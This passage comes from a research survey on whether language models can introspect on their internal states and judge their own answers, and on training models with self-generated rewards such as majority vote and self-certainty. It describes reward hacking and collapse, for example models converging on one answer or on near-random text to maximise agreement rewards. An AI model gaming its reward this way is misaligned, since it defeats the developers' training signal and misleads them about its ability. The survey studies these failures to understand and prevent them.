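Another of Lindsey's experiments comes much closer to self-judgement. He showed models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the assistant's turn himself with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the models whether they had meant to say it or had said it by accident. They typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

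Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the word appeared. This made Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident. It sometimes claimed to have meant the word and invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case it recognised that its reason was bizarre and backed down.

He ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. In one, he injected the vector for an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would make the model accept what was in its turn. The matching word's vector had a larger effect. In the other, he injected the matching vector after the word had appeared, while the model was reading the question about whether the word was an accident. This had no similar effect, so having bread in its activations while answering was not enough to make the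 model claim the word.

A model could recognise a word as an accident by working out from the text what it would have said, or by using a prediction it had already computed. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's verdict must have depended partly on its stored activations. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, compare the word in the text with the model's earlier prediction.

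This is the best evidence so far that a model's internal states affect its verdict on something in its own turn. But it does not establish that the model consulted a stored intention. The vector was applied to the sentence itself, which may have made the sentence seem connected with bread. If the model reread the altered sentence and worked out which word it suggested, it would also arrive at "bread". Lindsey allows for this possibility.

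Injection worked best slightly over halfway up the network. It had no effect here at the layer that had worked best in the detection experiment, about two-thirds of the way up. Noticing planted concepts and recognising its own words therefore probably rely on different mechanisms in the model, and a model that is good at the first may not be good at the second.

Recognising an unintended word is also different from recognising a wrong one. If someone typed 1812 into the model's turn as the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, this kind of check should catch it. It might also catch an error where the model gave 1494 a probability of 95% but sampling picked something else. But if the model had learned the wrong date, its answer would match its prediction and pass. This kind of check would also have missed most of the errors that Jin and colleagues studied, because the models tended to repeat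 them.

### Detecting something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). When a concept was injected, Qwen detected the injection 3.6% to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. These rates exclude garbled and irrelevant responses.

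The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had planted. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not identify it.

Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected the injection about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Correct guesses also came later in the reply, after about 43 words on average at one layer, while wrong guesses typically came after about 12. By then, continued injection had had time to push the model towards the right word. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own reactions.

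In a more damaging control, the researchers injected a concept into the model but asked whether *another* model, whose conversation it could read, had received one. At many layers, the model answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it answered yes clearly more often about itself, Qwen also answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it could feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

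At some layers, the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence of direct access, but later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt asking about the other model was much longer, and when they asked a model about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell just as low. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, the rate was much higher, though often still lower than when they asked the model about itself.

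A tendency to say yes may not explain all the false reports. A model might correctly detect something odd in its own processing but wrongly attribute it to whatever the question is about. Either way, the answer depends too much on the question's wording to be a reliable report about the model itself.

### An obsession planted through the prompt

In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on every trial with an altered activation. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslighting", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it. The prompt pushes the model towards the concept without anyone editing its activations.

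Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result when asked only whether or not there had been an injection, but they also often called the obsessive prompt an injection. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama tended to answer that its activations had changed, and Qwen that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed the three-way test.

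This is good evidence that the models were not detecting tampering itself, but weaker evidence that their reports did not depend on their internal states. An obsessive prompt and an injected vector may leave the model in similar states, and a monitor could register such a state without identifying its source, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The source hardly matters for grading answers, because a monitor that responded to anything unusual would be useful if mistakes triggered it.

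### Tracing the alarm

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They used transcoders, which approximate part of a layer as a large set of separate features that are easier to interpret.

They found a two-stage process. Some features, which they call gates, are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "No". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers restored the 200 most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification.

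The gates seem to develop in later training, after the model has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer has released versions from several stages of training, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on good responses alone did not produce it.

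Models may also detect more than they report. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a weaker injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. By the formula above, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.78, so the gain did not come only from the model saying yes more often. A trained vector that was always present raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false alarms.

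A "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model's states contain nothing to report. A habit of approving answers might hide a sign of error in the same way, but this is conjecture because the study did not ask models to judge answers.

### Finding the altered place

Asking a model *where* an injection was made avoids much of the problem with yes-or-no questions, because a tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose among ten places. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of ten words, or at none, and took the model's answer from its next token. On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The researchers had kept only concepts that the models located well in earlier trials,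 so these rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

They also found that some attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, while others affected where it said the change was. When they restored the "whether" heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly stopped reporting a location, even if the "where" heads still had that information. Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and does more than put it directly into words.

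In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with what a simple probe could detect in its activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered the activations on one of them, using a vector four times the typical size of the model's activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance with nine sentences. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

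In the early result, the model's states clearly contained information that its report left out. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The model's later success also depended on the layer at which the researchers made the change. When they used layer 6 instead of layer 0, its accuracy was only 37.7%.

Even when the transformer had random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels it learned from. An untrained transformer evidently carries traces of a disturbance forward to later tokens. A model may therefore be able to find the altered sentence just by reading an easily accessible trace, and it may be unable to inspect the rest of its computation.

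### Teaching a model to read its own states

Training can make reports more accurate without making them depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports closely matched the natural values. But when the researchers replaced those values while the model was running, the reports matched the new values no better than chance for neurons in late layers, at words some distance before the question. The models had apparently learned to predict a neuron's value from other information that usually went with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

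Their remedy was to include replaced values in the training. The models learned to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}},$$

where the first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and replaced values, and the last penalises changes in the model's ordinary output. This removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of natural values more accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, and the models used partly different attention heads for natural and replaced values. Success with planted states therefore does not guarantee success with natural ones.

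Confidence training could have the same problem, since a model may learn to base its stated confidence on how hard a question looks rather than on its own attempt to recall the answer. A test based on Tang and colleagues' method would alter the model's internal sign of uncertainty and check whether that confidence changes.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report states that arise in normal use and that researchers can check, such as the probability a model gave to the word that came next and how widely it spread its probability over possible words. Geiping reports that models can learn to do this without losing other abilities. Of the states in these studies, Geiping's are the most relevant to judging an answer, since they would show whether the model gave another answer nearly as much probability as 1494.

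### Labels and scores taken from hidden states

Other researchers have tested self-monitoring without planting anything. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, then asked them to label new sentences. The models did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a classifier did as well or better using only the vectors a model looks up for each word, before any layer has processed them. The labels largely reflected what the sentences were about. When they used labels that came from the activations but were unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. But arbitrary labels may be hard to learn from a few examples, so this failure does not prove that the models had no access to their activations.

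They found a similar problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a stored fact when the prompt contradicted it. For a question about the capital of France, a probe used only the words "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the probe picked the correct label out of three 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself.

Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations. They used a version of neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. But their models could choose what to write, and a model can produce "kind" activations just by writing a kind sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues removed this option in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn,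 the model received a score based on its activations, without being told what the score measured.

Four models showed no reliable control over their activations. In a test using film-review sentences, the activations became more positive whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. The task is hard because a model must work out what the score measures as well as change it. Lindsey had more success when he named the target in the prompt. Claude models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying an unrelated sentence than when told not to think about them. But this did not require privileged access, because the models were told the target.

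### What a mistake would have to leave behind

A model's report can depend on an internal state that the text does not reveal, at least when researchers have planted that state. This would help a model judge its own answers only if mistakes also left a distinctive trace. An injected vector disturbs the model's processing, but a mistake can come from normal processing. If a model learned the wrong date for the treaty, 1479, from its training text, recalling it may look just like recalling a correct date, and in that case an anomaly detector would miss the mistake.

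If the model is almost evenly split between two dates, that is more likely to leave a trace in its activations. The trace may be much fainter than an injected vector, though, and Ashuach and colleagues' probes found only a weak private signal on factual questions. It also wouldn't be hidden from outsiders as a planted vector is, since a copy of the model could recompute it.

The injection studies scored models on whether they noticed, named or located a change, or accepted a word as their own. None scored them on whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. A direct test would change how closely matched the competing answers are inside the model, keep the text the same, and see whether the model's answer to "Is that right?" changes. If it did, researchers would still need to compare the model's verdicts on unaltered answers with an outside judge's.

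## Agreement and confidence as a check and as a reward

Editing activations is a laborious way to find out how closely matched a model's competing answers are. It is much easier to ask the same question many times and count the replies. Self-consistency uses the count to choose an answer. A developer samples, say, 64 answers with some randomness switched on, ignores the working, groups the answers by their final result, and takes the most common one. With $a_1,\dots,a_N$ for the sampled results, the winner is

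$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share of samples that match the winner can also serve as a confidence score.

Voting can work even when a model is usually wrong, because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. Suppose a model dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494 in 40% of samples and to each of six wrong years in 10%. The correct year will then win a vote among 64 samples more than 99% of the time.

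Now suppose the model still gives the correct answer, 1494, in 40% of samples but gives 1479 in 45%. A single sample is still right 40% of the time, but voting now lowers accuracy. 1494 wins the vote about a third of the time with 64 samples and about 4% of the time with 1,000. More samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is right. In November 2026 researchers still lacked a formal account of when such votes are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

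### Related signals

Sampling 64 answers is expensive. A developer who can see the model's scores can get a similar signal from one answer, for example by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model could have written but didn't. If $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $t$, the entropy at that step is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_t(j)\log_2 p_t(j).$$

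When the probability is split equally between two dates, the entropy is 1 bit. When the split is 95% to 5%, it is about 0.29 bits.

Both measures depend on wording as well as on facts. A model might give 1494 every time but divide its probability between "It was signed in 1494" and "The treaty dates from 1494", so neither sentence has a high probability. Semantic entropy, one of the methods Meyer and colleagues review, deals with this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups.

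None of these signals requires first-person access, since an outsider can ask the question 64 times or use the weights to calculate the probabilities. An observer with 64 samples even has an advantage over the model in a single conversation, where the context contains only one answer.

### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Asking the model how confident it is can still work better than counting how many of its answers agree. In the September 2026 trivia test described earlier, Meyer and colleagues also drew three more answers to each question and scored the original answer by the share that matched it. The table gives the AUC of each signal.

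| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement did worst because the models often repeated their mistakes. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three extra samples, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A wrong answer with full agreement can at best tie with a right one, and the AUC counts a tie as half. DeepSeek's four repeated errors therefore limit its AUC to $(5 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2})/9 = 0.78$, and its actual score was close to that limit.

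Three samples often cannot distinguish an answer that a model gives 80% of the time from one it always gives. More samples would do so, but they would not expose an error that the model makes every time. Stated confidence did better than agreement on these questions, but no second model judged the answers, so the result is not evidence of privileged access. Averaging the two signals brought no reliable improvement.

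### Turning the signals into rewards

Developers can also train on these signals. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. A gold reward compares each answer with a reference answer. The majority-vote reward uses the winner of the model's own vote instead:

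$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = \hat{a}(x)],$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ is one of the sampled responses.

The self-certainty reward needs no vote. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely, and averages this over the response:

$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

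Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The reward is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. An entropy reward, $-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H_t$, works similarly. Other rewards use the probability of the whole response or the share of samples with the same meaning.

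### The case that training can only sharpen

If each question is considered separately, majority-vote training seems unable to correct a model's usual mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse training that rewards the majority answer but penalises large changes to the model. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training to the optimum, with the vote held fixed, multiplies the odds of the majority answer:

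$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion. With $\beta = 1$, three such rounds would raise the probability of 1479 from 45% to 69%, then 86%, then 94%, while the probability of 1494 would fall from 40% to 23%, then 10%, then 4%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but if the same answer keeps winning and every step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1.

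Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give a similar result, which they call model collapse. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model is most likely to give. Their proposition is that if training rewards the most frequent answer in each set of samples, then

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \to 1.$$

If $y^*$ is wrong, the model earns the highest possible reward for a wrong answer, which is a case of reward hacking.

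The proposition in effect assumes that the model's most likely answer always wins the vote. With 64 samples and the 45–40 split above, 1494 would win about a third of the early votes, and a lucky run could shift training towards the right date. On average, though, the votes move training towards 1479.

Counting votes also adds no information about correctness beyond what the sampled answers already carry, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. An outside check can add such information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking answers with a tool can reverse this.

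He and colleagues tested the argument by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one maths problem at a time, using an entropy-based reward. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Gains beyond the original vote

Training on many questions gives results that this argument does not predict. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without showing it the answers. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. On AIME 2024, a hard school maths competition, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's accuracy on single answers rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

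If training could only make the model favor its most common answer to each question separately, its accuracy could not exceed that of its original majority vote. Before training, this model's majority vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, the vote was right on 85.2%, and the model's single answers were, on average, more accurate than the original vote.

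Some of the improvement may come from shorter responses rather than better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the early ones may have been cut off before reaching an answer. After training with the method, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B also did slightly worse on a set of graduate-level science questions, and a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

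Zuo and colleagues suggest that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5 of 100 samples, one popular wrong answer in 15, and scattered wrong answers in the other 80. The popular wrong answer wins the vote, but the 80 scattered ones correctly receive no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

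This cannot be the whole explanation. In the example, the only rewarded answer is wrong, so training on that question alone would still make the popular error more common.

### Gains that later collapse

Agreement can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* On two of them, the model's best results matched those from training with ground-truth answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy improved at a similar rate at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

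When the reward is agreement among a model's samples, a model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. A developer can stop training when accuracy drops on a small set of questions with known answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped, as did taking the votes from the original model throughout. Collapse did not occur when the researchers trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the samples for each question soon agreed, after which every response earned the same reward, leaving nothing more to learn.

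*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five self-generated rewards and finds that all of them eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The model declined most slowly with majority-vote and self-certainty rewards, but even with the most stable majority-vote settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

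The result of training depends on the model as well as the reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph problems. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority vote produced lasting gains only for Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

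Rahman and colleagues got majority-vote training to work for a Llama model by first training it on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The model improved more if they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

The question-by-question argument explains neither the gains on MATH-500 nor the collapse on DAPO. By that argument, a model should settle on the answer it originally gave most often to each question, not give the same answer to every question. In both cases, training on some questions must have changed the answers to others.

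He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two problems it had not been trained on changed from wrong to right.

### How wrong votes cancel

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the gains by looking at how training combines many questions. Each training step makes a single change to the weights, based on a whole batch. Write $y_{ij}$ for the $j$-th response to question $x_i$, $r_{ij}$ for its reward, and $\bar{r}_i$ for the average reward on that question. The contribution of question $i$ and the total update are

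$$g_i(r) = \sum_j (r_{ij}-\bar{r}_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i), \qquad G(r) = \sum_i g_i(r).$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$ makes the response $y_{ij}$ more likely. Training moves them in this direction for responses with above-average rewards and in the opposite direction for the others.

When the majority vote on a question is right, the majority-vote and gold rewards make the same contribution to the update. The two updates differ only because of questions where the vote is wrong. The vote was right on only about a third of the questions used to train the main model, Qwen3 4B.

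In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions in the first batch on which the majority vote was wrong. For 82% of them, a small step along the majority-vote update would still have made the right answer more likely, because the other questions' contributions outweighed that of the wrong vote.

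Whether the wrong votes do damage in total depends on whether they push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-k)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $k$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update, and its length relative to that update, $R = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, is the misdirection. Shrinkage makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes where it goes. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

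$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-k}{\sqrt{(1-k)^2 + R^2}}.$$

Now take a batch of $B$ questions, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of which have wrong votes. Let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the gold contributions of different questions, $\rho_e$ the average alignment between the errors from wrong votes, and $c$ the typical size of an error relative to a gold contribution. Then

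$$R^2 = \varepsilon c^2\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection shrinks as the batch grows. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so over $n$ questions the length of their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the shared part of the gold contributions grows in proportion to $n$.

For example, suppose a third of the votes are wrong, $c = 1$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors are unrelated, the misdirection is 0.51 for a batch of 16 questions, 0.23 for 256 and 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors are as closely aligned as the gold contributions, the misdirection is 0.38 for 256 questions and never falls below 0.33, however large the batch.

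The measured errors from different questions were nearly unrelated. At the start of training, their average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The average cosine between gold contributions from different questions was 0.022 when the vote was right and 0.007 when it was wrong.

### Comparing the updates on five models

Even two gold updates do not match exactly if they come from different questions, because each question has its own effects. On the five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, the cosine between two such updates was between 0.37 and 0.84. They therefore divided the questions into halves and calculated

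$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

Here $X$ compares the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other, $Y$ compares two gold updates, and $Z$ compares two majority-vote updates. The result estimates the cosine between the two kinds of update without the noise from the choice of questions. For all five Qwen and Llama models, it was between 0.99 and 1.02 and could not be distinguished from 1.

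The comparison omits questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because the gold reward is then the same for every response. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3 4B. The majority-vote reward can still push the model towards a wrong answer when every response is wrong. Including the omitted questions left the corrected cosine close to 1 but raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, so they add a lot of noise to a single update.

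Wilson and colleagues then damaged the gold rewards on purpose. In one control they flipped a reward with probability $\varepsilon$, turning 1 into 0 or 0 into 1. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the average reward removes the constant $\varepsilon$, which leaves the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Random flips should therefore shorten the expected update without changing its direction, as long as they affect fewer than half the rewards.

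In the other control, the flips followed a shared rule: the longest correct responses were marked wrong, and the shortest wrong ones were marked correct. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B, on the same responses throughout.

| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold with random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
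| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold with random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold with flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold with flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Does not apply | 0.902 |
| A separate trained reward model | Does not apply | 0.982 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. With about a fifth of the rewards wrong in each case, random flips didn't change the direction of the update, but flips by length removed nearly all of its alignment with the gold update. With 31% of the rewards wrong, flips by length turned the update slightly away from the gold one.

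Self-certainty did worse than majority vote because it gives higher scores to the same kind of response on every question. Part of this was an effect of length. Correcting for length raised the cosine to 0.969, but the corrected figure was only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. The separate reward model, an external judge, also fell slightly short of majority vote. An outside judge with a consistent bias toward certain responses can evidently be a slightly worse guide for training than a vote with scattered errors, although Wilson and colleagues tested only one outside judge.

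Rahman and colleagues' results on wrong labels fit this account. They replaced some reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, so the effect also depends on the model's earlier training.

### Where gold training stays ahead

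Two updates can point in the same direction at every step and still lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B twice from the same starting point and on the same questions, once with each reward. They then tested both trained models on MATH-500, almost none of which appeared in the training questions.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Before training | After 20 steps with majority vote | After 20 steps with gold |
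|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 samples | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Single answers improved by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with gold training. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give in a single answer what its vote would already have chosen, while gold training also improved the vote considerably.

Majority-vote training corrected some votes. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the original vote was wrong on 66, and after training it was right on 13 of those (19.7%). Resampling alone would change 7.3%.

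Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap with gold training, so misdirection within each step is probably not the cause of the gap. The errors may instead build up across steps. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would.

To prevent collapse, Shafayat and colleagues took the votes from the original model. Here, after 20 steps, the original model's votes were almost as accurate as the current model's, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Fixed votes may make training both slower and more stable.

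Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail where many questions invite the same misconception, because those errors would add up. The collapse on DAPO may have a similar cause. Once a model starts giving the same answer to many questions, its wrong votes all go to that answer and no longer cancel. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 questions per step. In Wilson and colleagues' models, it took roughly 40 to 70 for the shared part of the gold update to outweigh the question-specific noise. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted 26 steps, while the collapse on DAPO began after at least 400.

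## Rewards taken from a model's own verdicts

A majority vote works only when answers can match, as dates and numbers can. Two essays or proofs almost never match, so developers who want a reward for such work without paying people to grade it often have the model grade its own output. The grades serve as the reward, and the updated model then writes and grades the next batch.

### Written principles and self-assigned scores

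*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of this loop, used at Anthropic. The researchers gave harmful requests to an assistant trained only to be helpful. It answered, criticised its answer using one of about ten written principles, and rewrote it, often several times. After training on the rewritten answers, it produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer from each pair that fitted a principle better. The researchers combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward.

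Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. But people wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels, and the preference model stayed fixed while it was used to train the assistant.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used no separate judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. They paired its highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

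After training on the human data alone, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. One round of self-graded training raised this to 15.38% and a second to 20.44%. The model also became a slightly better judge, ranking pairs of answers as people did 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But most of the improvement in its judging came from the human-based examples, which had already raised that figure from 65.1% to 78.7%.

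The answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may have swayed GPT-4's judgments. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking. A follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, also had the model grade its own grades. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says this was because a judge that stops improving can encourage such hacking.

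### Recent systems

More recent systems usually combine the model's grades with outside information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the models trained with explicit evaluation criteria. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the results become its reward. Its developers also keep training K2 as a judge on problems with checkable answers, to try to improve its judgement on tasks that lack such answers.

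*AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that reasons about sound. A copy of the model compares its lines of reasoning in pairs, and this score is added to a reward for the final answer:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{self-critique}}.$$

The self-critique then mainly distinguishes between lines of reasoning that do equally well on the outcome. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has a model write marking criteria before it answers, then rewards the answer for meeting both the model's own criteria and a reference set. If the reward depended only on the model's own criteria, the model could earn a high reward by writing trivial ones.

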